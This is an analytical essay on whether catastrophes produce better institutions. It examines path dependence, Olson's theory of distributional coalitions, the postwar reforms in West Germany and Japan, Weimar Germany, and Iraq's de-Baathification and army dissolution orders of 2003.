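# Do catastrophes produce better institutions afterward?

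## The claim and how to test it

Historians, economists and political scientists have long disagreed about how catastrophes affect the societies that survive them. Some think a war, a plague or an economic collapse can free a society from bad institutions that it could not otherwise escape. (An institution here is a lasting rule or body that governs how people act together, such as a court, a tax system, an electoral law or a treaty.) Others think catastrophes mostly strengthen whoever already held power, or leave the state too weak to govern well. The disagreement matters in practice because some conceivable measures against dangerous artificial intelligence, such as shutting down shared infrastructure, would themselves be severe shocks to society.

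The economist Milton Friedman stated a strong form of the hopeful view in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, because private and especially governmental arrangements are subject to a "tyranny of the status quo". In 1993 the economists Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli built a formal model in which crises "may be welfare-enhancing and hence desirable". Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* describes this idea as hugely influential.

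The strongest version of the claim is that societies keep harmful arrangements because leaving them is too hard, even for people who can see a better one. On this view, a large enough shock makes leaving easier, either by destroying what people had invested in the old arrangement or by making it unbearable to continue.

### Why bad arrangements last

The diagnosis rests on path dependence, in which earlier choices make change hard, so an arrangement persists even when people know of a better one. For example, suppose cars arrive on an island all at once, before anyone has made a rule about which side to drive on. Each driver is safer on the side that most others use. If chance puts slightly more drivers on one side, others join them, which makes that side safer still, and soon nobody can sensibly drive on the other.

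The economist W. Brian Arthur devised the example, and his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) set out the theory behind it. When technologies improve as more people adopt them, early chance events can commit an economy to one that may not be the most efficient. Ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily shift the economy to another. The economic historian Paul David had made a similar argument about the QWERTY keyboard in 1985.

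In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to politics. He treats path dependence as a process of increasing returns: each step along a path raises the benefit of staying on it relative to the alternatives, which makes leaving harder. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. The share of red settles at a different value in each trial, and that value depends mostly on the early draws.

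Arthur listed four conditions that produce this pattern: high set-up costs, learning, gains from coordination, and self-fulfilling expectations. The economic historian Douglass North argued that institutions meet all four. A court system, for instance, is expensive to create. Judges and lawyers get better with practice. Its rulings are worth more to each person when everyone else obeys them too, and people make plans assuming it will still be there next year.

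The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets ought to prevent serious mistakes of this kind. If an option is worse now but better in the long run, investors can profit by backing it early, and patents and capital markets let them capture the later gains. Pierson grants that this objection has some force for firms choosing between technologies. But nobody can patent a better constitution, and a badly run ministry rarely has a competitor that could take its customers. Voters also struggle to tell which part of a government is failing, and politicians have short time horizons.

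That seems right, but it explains why institutions last, and the claim needs an explanation of why *bad* ones in particular do. Increasing returns protect an honest court just as well as a corrupt one. Whether a random restart helps therefore depends on how good the existing institutions are compared with what history usually produces. In the urn, the average share of red across many fresh trials is one half. If red is the better colour, restarting an urn that has settled at 10% red gains 40 percentage points on average, while restarting one that has settled at 90% loses 40.

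The philosopher William MacAskill makes this kind of argument about democracy. He thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun, so a global collapse would probably make it less democratic. The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum essay *Would democracy and good values recover* finds the existing arguments too confident, partly because democracies may survive such a disaster disproportionately well. Even so, its author probably agrees with MacAskill about the average outcome. Defenders of the claim therefore need a reason to think that the choices people make after a shock will be better than a random draw.

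### How a shock could help

Choices enter the theory through the critical juncture, a short period in which the usual constraints loosen and choices have lasting effects. The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen, who wrote *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), think that Arthur's island misleads students of politics because powerful people usually steer the outcome. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, for example, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere, so European drivers did not end up on the right by accident. Capoccia and Kelemen add that a juncture can end with the old arrangement back in place, and that upheaval in one institution, such as the party system, may leave others untouched.

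A shock may lead to better choices about institutions by weakening vested interests. The economist Mancur Olson thought that stable societies accumulate what he called distributional coalitions, organised groups that seek a larger share of income for their members rather than more output for everyone. He used the destruction of these groups to explain the recovery of West Germany and Japan after 1945. When such groups are ruined or discredited, fewer people have both the motive and the means to stop reform.

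A shock may also make delay more painful. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen modelled reform as a war of attrition, in which each group holds out in the hope that another will bear the burden. Waiting hurts everyone, and a deep enough crisis makes it hurt so much that one group gives in. The economist Dani Rodrik shows in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996) how this can help other reforms pass. He divides the income a reform would shift between groups by the efficiency gain it would bring. For abolishing an import tariff, the ratio is roughly 1/(μ × ε × t), where μ is the share of the affected imports in consumption, ε measures how strongly demand for imports responds to price, and t is the tariff rate. With values of 0.2, 2 and 0.5, five pesos change hands for every peso gained, and the losers will fight the reform. If a government in the middle of very high inflation bundles the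 tariff cut with a stabilisation programme that raises everyone's income by 10%, the ratio for the whole bundle falls well below one, and groups that would have blocked the tariff cut alone may accept it.

Shocks can also open a policy window, a period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The idea comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the political agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe such windows as often fleeting. Sudden, harmful events often open them, though *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that the effects of such events vary over time and between fields. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone can use them because attention shifts to another problem before a solution can be worked out from scratch, so the proposal has to exist already.

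Friedman argued that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around. Those ideas can be bad, so this is a weaker basis for optimism than it may sound. When Latin American governments finally responded to the debt crisis of the 1980s, they overhauled trade and industrial policies that, in Rodrik's view, had little to do with causing it. He attributes this partly to advice from economists and the World Bank.

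Finally, a shock may clear structures that kept land in old uses. An owner gains little by replacing a sound but outdated building while the neighbours keep theirs, so a district can stay as it is long after most of its owners would prefer something else. A fire removes many buildings at once and lets the owners choose again together. Of the four mechanisms, this is perhaps the easiest to believe, but it bears least directly on institutions, because a better street plan does not in itself improve the courts.

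### How a shock could harm

Incumbents, meaning those who hold power or privileged positions when the shock comes, are often best placed to exploit it. The law frequently helps them. About 90% of the world's constitutions explicitly provide for states of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and these provisions typically give the executive extra powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 emergency declarations and classifies 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful.

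In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and reported that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%. The direction of cause is less clear, because democracies that were already weakening may be more likely to declare emergencies. Still, the finding fits entrenchment, in which a shock or the response to it strengthens incumbents.

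A shock can also strip the state of staff and revenue. The hopeful view rests on the unstated assumption that state capacity, a government's ability to tax, administer, keep order and carry out its decisions, survives the shock. But the destruction that ruins a distributional coalition may also kill tax officials and burn land registers. Reformers could then pass a law without being blocked, but the state couldn't enforce it.

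After a catastrophe, people may trust each other less and plan less far ahead. Those who have lost their savings and expect more trouble have good reason to take what they can now. But courts and tax systems depend on people obeying and paying today because they expect others to do so tomorrow. MacAskill, as quoted in *Would democracy and good values recover*, expects culture after a global catastrophe to be less cooperative and less trusting for this sort of reason. This is a forecast, and small disasters might well affect trust differently from very large ones.

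The remaining danger is that hasty measures become permanent. Increasing returns begin to entrench an emergency measure as soon as it starts, as an agency hires staff, firms win contracts, and officials learn the new procedures. One result is the ratchet effect, the tendency of government powers to grow in an emergency and shrink only part of the way back. A shock gives great weight to the next few decisions, the equivalent of draws from the urn, just when people have the least time to think about them.

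### What counts as better

To test whether institutions get better after catastrophes, this report compares them on accountability, the rule of law, state capacity and the breadth of political rights. Accountability means that people outside the government can question, punish or remove those who govern. The rule of law means that officials obey known rules and that courts can make them do so. The breadth of political rights means how many people may vote, speak and organise.

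The legal scholars Huq and Ginsberg (2018) name competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law as the institutional bases of democracy, which covers most of this list. Capacity is separate and can move in the opposite direction. A government that builds an efficient secret police has gained capacity and lost accountability, and a single score for "institutions" would hide both changes. Huq and Ginsberg also find that slow erosion is now a greater danger to democracies than sudden collapse, so a country that looks healthy a year after a shock may not be.

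Fast growth after a disaster is not on the list, although people often cite it. Suppose a country's output falls from 100 to 70 in the year of a disaster, then grows by 6% a year for five years. It reaches about 94. A neighbour that escaped the disaster and grew by 2% in all six years reaches about 113. The first country grew faster after the disaster but is still much poorer than it would have been without it. Rebuilding also adds to measured output even when the same people run the country under the same rules. Even if institutions do improve, that doesn't show the disaster was worth having, because the deaths and ruin it caused also count.

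### Traps in the evidence

The hardest thing to know is what would have happened without the shock. Countries also reform when there is no crisis. Rodrik mentions Australia, Colombia and Portugal as countries that reformed their economies without one, and Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 after a vote in parliament. If a country was already on its way to giving more people the vote when war broke out, the war may have contributed nothing to the result.

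Researchers also bias their results when they choose cases by outcome. Someone explaining a reform naturally looks back for its origin and often finds a crisis, but this method misses the crises after which nothing changed. Capoccia and Kelemen call these "near misses" and insist that studies include them. Capoccia's work on Europe between the world wars compares democracies that broke down with democracies that survived. A related problem is harder to fix. Societies that fail badly enough leave few records, so the worst outcomes are the most likely to be missing from any sample.

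Rodrik's more basic complaint is that reform after crisis is no more surprising than "smoke following fire", because people consider reform when current policy is failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of failing policy. Worse, no evidence can refute the hypothesis. If a country in crisis has not reformed, defenders of the hypothesis reply that the crisis was not yet severe enough. In Rodrik's figures, annual inflation before stabilisation was 16% in India and 23,455% in Bolivia, so no single level of severity marks the point at which governments act. A theory of reform needs to explain why South Korea's politicians changed course at the first hint of trouble while Brazil's went to the brink of hyperinflation several times.

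The objection is correct about this way of arguing, but researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the threshold for a crisis before they look at the outcome. *Do Crises Cause Reform?* (Meseguer Yebra, 2007) describes one such rule, from the economist Aaron Tornell, which counts inflation as a crisis if it is at least 40% and has risen by at least 125% from the previous year. Researchers also need to fix the date at which they measure the outcome. Governments typically responded to the debt crisis of the 1980s by tightening their economic restrictions, and even Chile, which had opened its economy in the 1970s, at first raised its import tariff. A researcher who measured the outcome in 1983 would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from one who measured it in 1991.

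A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 100 states suffer a shock. Afterwards, 20 have better institutions, 60 have the same ones as before, and 20 vanish from the record. The success rate is 20%. A historian who works from surviving records sees only 80 states and reports 25%. A colleague who starts from the 20 reformed states finds that a shock preceded every reform. Someone who calls a shock "severe" only if it led to reform gets a success rate of 100% for severe shocks, by definition.

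Even the 20% improvement rate among all 100 states that had a shock does not measure the effect of the shocks. For that we would need another 100 states that were alike in every relevant way but had no shock. If 20 of those improved over the same years, the shocks had no net effect on the number of improvements. If 5 did, the shocks produced a net gain of 15. If 30 did, the shocks prevented more improvements than they caused. We could not tell these three cases apart by studying only the 20 states that improved after a shock.

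## West Germany and Japan after 1945

Defenders of the claim cite West Germany and Japan more often than any other countries. Both lost a total war and were occupied, and both soon had elected governments and fast-growing economies. West German output rose by nearly 8% a year in the 1950s (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008, *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*). Britain, a natural comparison because it fought the same war but escaped defeat and occupation, grew by less than 3% a year.

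### Olson's argument

Mancur Olson's explanation, in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), starts from the difficulty of organising. Every firm in an industry gains from a tariff on competing imports, even if it paid nothing towards the lobbying, so each would rather let the others pay. A handful of firms can watch one another and shame those that don't contribute. Millions of consumers can't, so anyone organising them has to offer members something extra, such as cheap insurance. Organising therefore takes a long time, and narrow groups tend to manage it first.

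Narrow groups also have little reason to care about the economy as a whole. Heckelman, in *Explaining the Rain* (2007), describes growth in Olson's theory as a kind of public good, whose benefits go mostly to people who did nothing to produce it. Suppose the members of a trade association earn 1% of national income. If they pay for a campaign that makes the country £100 million richer, they receive about £1 million. If they win an import quota that transfers £100 million to them, they keep all of it. Even if the quota costs the country £1 billion in lost output, their share of the loss is only £10 million.

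Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed* compares such groups to wrestlers in a china shop, who break more than they carry away. A union that covers half the workforce has better incentives because its members would bear about half of any damage it did.

Olson thought that these distributional coalitions accumulate as long as a country stays stable. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021), his theory implies that they make decisions slowly and fix prices more often than quantities. They also delay new technologies and keep workers and capital from moving, which slows growth.

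Totalitarian government and Allied occupation had crushed or abolished the coalitions in Germany and Japan, which peaceful politics could not do. Olson expected such countries to grow quickly "after a free and stable legal order is established", as Econlib quotes him. Britain, with its old craft unions and trade associations intact, lagged behind. The legal order has to be stable because Olson expected constant instability to open up new ways of extracting favours. His theory therefore implies that countries grow best after a single upheaval followed by decades of calm.

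### Tests of the theory

Olson's own statistical evidence came from the American states. Older states had higher union membership, and both age and union membership were correlated with slower income growth. He counted the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War, arguing that Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. But the southern states were also poorer, and poor states had more room to catch up, so their faster growth in the 1960s may have had nothing to do with lobbies.

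In *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (1988), Oates and Wallis repeated the exercise with data for the whole twentieth century. They found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly once other factors are held constant. Only one version of their analysis supported Olson, and in it they assumed that his coalitions caused all migration between states.

Another test compares industries within a country. If coalitions take time to form, new industries should be freer of them than old ones, and this advantage should be larger in Britain than in Germany. Greenspun (2009), in *How Rich Countries Die*, reports that a researcher named Murrell found this pattern. This test is better than the comparison of states, but it isn't decisive, because old German industries such as coal were recovering from a collapse, which would also have narrowed the gap between old and new.

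Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works on the theory and judged that they generally, though not universally, support it. I would find this count more convincing if the works had tested the whole argument.

Only a few tests of Olson's theory checked whether stable countries accumulate coalitions. Most related stability directly to growth, which is a serious problem because the countries with the worst upheavals had usually also fallen furthest below their normal output. Olson's theory and simple recovery both predict that such countries will grow fast.

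### What the occupiers changed

The political changes were large, and foreigners made or supervised most of them. In February 1946 the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, rejected a cautious Japanese draft constitution and wrote their own in about a week. Their draft moved sovereignty from the emperor to the people, guaranteed women equal rights and renounced war. In West Germany, local politicians wrote the Basic Law of 1949 on Allied instructions and subject to Allied approval. It created a strong constitutional court and allowed parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor.

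Japan's land reform fits Olson's argument best. Under a law of October 1946, absentee landlords had to sell all their tenanted land to the state, and resident landlords in most of the country could keep only about a hectare of theirs. The state resold the land to tenants at prices that inflation soon made trivial. Tenants worked nearly half of Japan's farmland before the reform and about a tenth afterwards. Officials in the agriculture ministry had wanted to help tenants since the 1920s, but landlords had obstructed them in parliament. Defeat in the war broke the landlords' hold as a vested interest, and a reform proposal was ready by then.

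The occupiers made less progress in breaking up the zaibatsu, the family-owned conglomerates that dominated Japanese industry. They dissolved the holding companies at the top of Mitsui, Mitsubishi and others, and took the families' shares. In 1948 they listed 325 companies for possible break-up, but spared nearly all of them once the US government decided it wanted a strong Japanese economy. They left the big banks intact, and many of the old member companies regrouped around those banks.

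In June 1948 the western Allies replaced Germany's nearly worthless currency with the Deutsche Mark. Savers eventually received about 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones in the bank. Ludwig Erhard, who ran economic policy in the American and British zones, lifted many price controls at the same time. Goods that shopkeepers had been hoarding appeared in their windows almost overnight.

Both countries ended up with plainly better institutions than they had in 1944, judged by accountability, the rule of law and political rights. The gain looks smaller compared with 1928, when Germany was a parliamentary democracy in which women could vote and Japan held its first election open to all adult men. The Depression had helped bring the Nazis to power, so part of the improvement after 1945 was repairing damage from an earlier crisis.

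East Germany fits the claim less well. It suffered the same defeat, and its Soviet occupiers removed more of the old order than the western Allies did, breaking up the large estates, taking over industry and dismissing most of the judges. A one-party dictatorship followed and lasted forty years. Defeat allowed the occupiers to replace institutions, but the kind of institutions they built depended on who the occupiers were.

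Wartime destruction may have helped Japan's new pacifist constitution to last. Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi (2025) find in *Martyrs, Morale, and Militarism* that wartime deaths moved voters to the right, because commemorating the dead benefited right-wing parties, while the devastation of buildings durably weakened support for war. They estimate that without American area bombing, the Liberal Democratic Party would have won the two-thirds majority in the lower house that it needed to begin revising the constitution. This is an effect on an institution, not just on growth, but the bombing only helped preserve a rule that Americans had already written.

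### What survived

Much of the old order survived intact, above all in the parts of the state that ran the economy. MacArthur's staff governed through the existing Japanese ministries because they were too few, and knew too little Japanese, to replace them. Chalmers Johnson, in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), traced the ministry that guided Japan's post-war industry back to the wartime Munitions Ministry and to officials who had learned their methods in the 1930s. John Dower's *Embracing Defeat* (1999) describes what this report calls entrenchment: the occupation strengthened the economic bureaucrats by abolishing the armed forces and weakening the zaibatsu, their main rivals for power.

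Eichengreen and Ritschl describe similar continuity in West Germany. The occupiers quickly revived the trade unions of the 1920s, often with the same leaders and again organised into some 16 industrial unions. Most of the people who had organised the war economy went on to run big business and its associations. The Americans split up the large Berlin banks, but the regional successors of Deutsche Bank kept a joint shadow board that approved large loans, and the banks merged again after West Germany regained its sovereignty in 1955. The Allies' division of the chemical giant IG Farben into four companies was one of the few break-ups that lasted.

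Economic rules survived too. In 1957 a competition law finally made most cartels illegal, a real change in a country whose courts had enforced cartel agreements since 1897. But it exempted the sectors that governments had regulated after the Depression, and much of the law for those sectors closely copied rules from the 1930s. Even Erhard's reforms had wartime roots. In 1943 the top industry association had paid him to plan for the post-war economy, despite orders forbidding it.

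The coalitions that Olson thought defeat had destroyed were largely back within a few years. Eichengreen and Ritschl argue that stable arrangements even helped the recovery, because firms and workers knew the rules. That seems plausible for unions and business associations, and more so for the ministries, since a reform needs officials to carry it out. By contrast, the Americans who occupied Iraq in 2003 removed many senior officials from its ministries.

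Many officials in West Germany had served the Nazi dictatorship and were slow to prosecute its crimes. *Die Akte Rosenburg* (2016), by Manfred Görtemaker and Christoph Safferling, found that 77% of senior officials in the justice ministry in 1957 had belonged to the Nazi party. The new courts and constitution still improved the rule of law.

### Recovery without reform

If the coalitions survived, something else has to explain the growth, and the obvious candidate is rebuilding. Economists often assume that output is proportional to the cube root of capital when labour and technology are held fixed. Under this assumption, a country that loses 30% of its capital keeps about 89% of its output (0.7^(1/3)). If it rebuilds over ten years, the recovery adds about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth without any change in institutions.

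That is useful but far too small to account for growth of 8%. The explanation also doesn't fit West Germany, which had lost surprisingly little capital. Industrial capacity in 1948 was 13% higher than in 1936, because wartime investment had outweighed the bombing. But the ability to use that capacity collapsed. From mid-1944 the Allies bombed railways, power supplies and fuel plants, and factories that were still standing could not get coal. Output fell by about two thirds in a year. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 69% between 1944 and 1946, compared with 12% in Britain.

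A collapse of this kind leaves room for very fast growth. In 1950 West German output per head was still 30 to 40% below its 1941 level. Closing a gap of 35% over ten years adds about 4.4 percentage points a year, more than half of the growth people called a miracle. Workers leaving small farms for industry added at most about 0.7 points. West German productivity growth averaged 5.4% a year in the 1950s but 1.8% between 1960 and 1973, about the same as Britain's. Olson could reply that new coalitions had formed by then, but in his theory they form slowly.

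Eichengreen and Ritschl also compared 15 western European countries and found that those whose output had fallen furthest grew fastest in the 1950s. After they allowed for this fall and for the size of the farm sector, West Germany grew only about 0.6 points a year faster than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With so few countries, the result doesn't rule out some benefit from new institutions, but it leaves much less growth for them to explain.

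Evidence from Britain supports Olson more strongly. Many British workplaces had several competing craft unions, a legacy of early industrialisation, and research on 137 industries found that productivity grew up to a percentage point a year more slowly where unions competed in this way. Old organisations may well have slowed Britain down, even if their destruction does not explain Germany's boom.

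Bombed cities provide a separate test of whether destruction frees a society from its past. If history alone had determined a city's location, a large enough shock might have moved its people and firms elsewhere for good. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein examined 303 Japanese cities. American bombers had attacked 66 of them and destroyed about half the built-up area of the typical target, while roughly four fifths of the 303 were almost untouched. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings to estimate how much of each city's wartime population change came from bombing, then measured how much of that change later growth reversed.

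The typical bombed Japanese city had regained its relative size by 1960, or by 1965 in an estimate that allows for prewar growth. Even Hiroshima, which lost more than a fifth of its people and two thirds of its built-up area, returned to its earlier growth trend. Government reconstruction money made little difference. In later work on 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically recovered even the particular industries they had before the bombing.

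Recovery varied more among German cities. *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities During World War II* (Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm, 2002) applied the same method to about 100 of them. By 1963, western cities had made up roughly half of their relative loss, while eastern cities had made up essentially none, though the eastern sample has only about 20 cities. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm think the two economic systems are the most likely reason. West Germany built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961 and aimed to restore its old cities, while East Germany built half a million and favoured new industrial towns.

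These results suggest that destruction alone does not free a society from its past. The old pattern of city sizes returned where governments let people rebuild as they liked, and changed lastingly where a new regime had other plans. However, city size is not an institution, and a city can regain its population while changing its buildings and street plan, as Boston did after its fire of 1872.

### Aid and the Cold War

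The victors also paid for some of the recovery. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe $12.5 billion between 1948 and 1951. *The Marshall Plan* (Crafts 2011) puts this at only about 2% of the recipients' annual output on average. If all of it had gone into investment, and the capital stock was worth two years' output, capital would have grown about one percentage point faster each year and output about 0.35 points faster. The best direct estimate of the effect on output growth is 0.3 points. West Germany received less than Britain, both in dollars and as a share of output, so aid alone cannot explain why West Germany grew faster.

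Brad DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1993 that the conditions attached to Marshall Plan aid mattered more than the money. They called the plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning a loan or grant to a government in return for economic reform. Recipients promised sound finances and freer trade. The aid also backed the European Payments Union, which let a country use a surplus with one neighbour to cover a deficit with another. Trade within western Europe more than doubled between 1950 and 1958. In France and Italy, aid may have ended the kind of war of attrition that Alesina and Drazen modelled, by reducing one side's losses if it gave in.

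Crafts accepts that these indirect effects were probably larger than the direct ones but doubts that anyone can measure them. American leverage had limits. The United States made no serious attempt to stop Britain nationalising its industries, and it released funds to moderate governments in France and Italy whatever their policies, because it feared the communists more. Spain was left out of the Marshall Plan but still opened its economy in 1959. Western Europe also began with competent governments and long experience of markets, which most places now proposed for a "new Marshall Plan" lack.

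Congress would not have paid for such a plan without the Cold War. The same rivalry brought American protection, through NATO in Europe and a security treaty with Japan. France could tolerate a strong German steel industry while American troops stood between the two countries and the Soviet Union, and Japan could keep its military spending low. But the Cold War also cut reform short. It was the main reason Washington gave up trying to break up Japan's large companies and let many purged politicians and businessmen return.

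### Germany after 1918

Germany's defeat in the First World War had also brought down a regime. The Kaiser fled, women gained the vote, and the constitution of 1919 was among the most democratic in the world, but Hitler became chancellor in 1933. Output per head stayed below its pre-1914 trend throughout the interwar years.

Under Olson's theory, the explanation is that the defeat of 1918 left the coalitions intact. This is partly right. The imperial army's officers, the judges and the great landowners of the east all kept much of their power, and many of them despised the republic. After 1945 the army was gone, and the landowners had lost their estates to Poland, the Soviet Union and the East German land reform. Their removal probably made democracy safer. But the unions and business associations, which matter most for Olson's account of growth, looked much the same in the 1950s as in the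 1920s.

The victors acted very differently after the Second World War than after the First. In 1921 they set Germany's reparations at 132 billion gold marks, although they never expected to collect most of it. The US Senate refused to ratify the peace treaty, and a promised Anglo-American guarantee of French security lapsed. France, left to enforce the settlement itself, occupied the Ruhr in 1923. The German government paid striking workers there with printed money, which helped turn high inflation into hyperinflation. After 1945 the United States stayed involved in Europe. The currency reform and a 1953 agreement in London wrote down West Germany's debts, and its public debt remained below 25% of national income until the 1970s. Britain's public debt was 175% of national income at the start of the postwar period.

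The Allies also occupied the whole country in 1945, so few Germans could believe that their army had been undefeated in the field, as many had after 1918. West German democracy then had time to earn support before it faced a severe slump, unlike the Weimar Republic. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work.

Two defeats are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. They are also not independent, because the people who planned the second peace remembered the first. American officials who argued against heavy reparations after 1945 pointed to the 1920s, and the Parliamentary Council wrote the Basic Law's rule on removing chancellors to keep governments from collapsing as they had under Weimar.

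## Iraq after 2003 and Haiti after 2010

The Americans who planned the occupation of Iraq modelled their purge of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party on the removal of Nazis in Germany after 1945, but meant it to be much milder. Within three years Iraq was in a civil war. In Haiti, an earthquake destroyed much of the state in 2010. Donors promised billions of dollars to rebuild, but gangs now control large parts of the capital. In both countries a shock removed much of the old government before anyone had a working replacement.

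### The two orders

American-led forces took Baghdad on 9 April 2003. L. Paul Bremer, a former diplomat, arrived on 12 May to run the Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq for the next 14 months. He issued his two most controversial orders before the end of May.

The Coalition Provisional Authority's first order, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), dismissed members of the Ba'ath Party's top four ranks from public jobs and banned them from future ones. It also required the removal of all full party members, whatever their rank, from the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals.

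Nobody knows exactly how many people de-Baathification affected. In ADST's *De-Baathification and Dismantling the Iraqi Army* (2016), an oral-history interview, Bremer gives a figure of about 20,000, or 1% of the party's two million members. *Occupying Iraq*, a 2009 history by the research organisation RAND, gives some 30,000. Pfiffner's *US Blunders in Iraq* (2010) puts the total at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers. The occupiers had no official list of party members, so the low figures began as guesses about who held which rank. The *Conclusions* of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the war, found that including the party's fourth rank raised the number potentially affected from about 5,000 to about 30,000.

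The Coalition Provisional Authority's second order, *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), abolished the army, navy, air force, defence ministry and intelligence services. In a memo four days earlier, Bremer had counted about 400,000 employees at the defence ministry alone. Pfiffner puts the armed forces at 385,000. He also counts 285,000 people from the Interior Ministry, but Bremer's memo kept that ministry because it ran the police. The order presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was a senior Baathist and denied him severance pay and a pension unless he could show otherwise.

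### From dismissal to insurgency

Iraq first lost administrators to the purge. According to Pfiffner, the health ministry lost a third of its staff and eight of its twelve most senior officials. Such losses were predictable when people were dismissed by rank. Dougherty explains in *De-Ba\`thification in Iraq* (2014) that many Iraqis had joined the party because a job required it, to get better health care, or out of fear. The people who knew how to run a hospital or a power station were therefore likely to be members. Someone who had committed abuses from a junior rank, however, could keep his post.

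The orders also supplied the insurgency with recruits. Hundreds of thousands of men with military training had lost their wages in a country where unemployment was at least 28%. The second order promised most of them a single payment but didn't specify the amount or date. The occupiers agreed to pay salaries to 250,000 former soldiers only in June, after weeks of demonstrations, including one in which two Iraqis were killed. Bremer had recommended in a memo that most military pensions be paid because cutting them off might bring more terrorism and crime. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad warned him that the purge alone would drive 30,000 to 50,000 Baathists underground by nightfall.

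The third step took longer. In the autumn of 2003 Bremer handed the purge to the Governing Council, a body of Iraqi politicians he had helped to choose, and the council put Ahmad Chalabi, a returned exile, in charge of it. Sunni Arabs had dominated the upper ranks of the Baath Party, so a purge by rank fell hardest on them. The council had divided its own seats by sect and ethnicity, and it divided the ministries the same way. After the elections of 2005, parties treated ministries as spoils and filled them with supporters. Dougherty reports that the interior and health ministries, both under Shia parties, removed nearly all their Sunni staff.

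Politicians also used the purge against election rivals. Neither Bremer's order nor the 2005 constitution gave it an end date. Two months before the 2010 parliamentary election, the commission in charge disqualified more than 500 candidates. The main secular list, which drew most of its support from Sunnis, lost over 70. The two largest Shia lists, one of which included Chalabi as a candidate, lost 50 between them. This is an example of the ratchet effect, although the people who kept the emergency power in place were not the ones who had created it.

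The parties that gained most from the fall of Saddam Hussein's regime had organised before it fell. The Kurdish parties already governed the north, and the main Shia Islamist parties had spent years in exile building networks and, in some cases, militias. Iraqis who might have preferred a non-sectarian party had to build one from nothing. Iraq therefore did not have the period without organised groups that Olson's theory implies will follow the destruction of an old order.

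### The defence of the orders

Bremer defends both decisions, and parts of his defence are strong. On 17 April, before Bremer had joined the government, General John Abizaid reported that no Iraqi army unit was still under arms. Looters had wrecked the barracks. Most of the enlisted men were Shia conscripts whose officers had brutalised them, so recalling them would have meant sending American soldiers into villages to force them back. The old army had used chemical weapons on Kurdish civilians, and Kurdish leaders told Bremer that they would secede if it returned. When US Marines recalled a brigade in Fallujah in 2004, it went over to the insurgents.

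Bremer also denies that the purge gutted the ministries. He says the ministers and their deputies had already fled, while most civil servants stayed at their desks but worked slowly because they had learned under Saddam to fear making decisions. He cites polls in which about 95% of Iraqis supported the purge. He admits one serious mistake, which was putting politicians in charge of it instead of a panel of Iraqi lawyers.

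Pfiffner replies that the Americans had helped to empty the barracks. From June 2002, their aircraft dropped leaflets telling Iraqi soldiers not to fight and promising them a place in the army afterwards. By mid-May 2003, 137,000 men had applied to rejoin. RAND thinks the occupiers should have put the whole army on inactive status, kept paying it and recalled people selectively. That would have met most of Bremer's objections, because it did not require bringing back conscripts or old units.

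Keeping the Iraqi army might not have prevented the insurgency. Bremer kept the police, and they became a serious source of insecurity for several years, while the new army eventually became fairly competent. RAND concludes that the failure to rebuild either force quickly mattered more than the choice between keeping and dissolving them. The comparison is rough, because much of the police force had deserted too. Still, it counts against the common view that the order to dissolve the army alone caused the insurgency. Many Sunnis would also have fought the occupation even if they had been kept on full pay.

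Much of the state's weakness predated the orders. Mismanagement and sanctions had run down the power grid, hospitals and schools before the war, and looters stripped public buildings after Saddam fell. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, argues that American mistakes, including too few troops and poor planning, made these problems much worse. That seems the fairest division of blame. The invasion would have left Iraq with a weak state in any case, but the purge made the state harder to repair and gave one side of a sectarian conflict a legal way to exclude the other. The Iraq Inquiry also judged that the purge could have done far less damage if it had spared the fourth rank.

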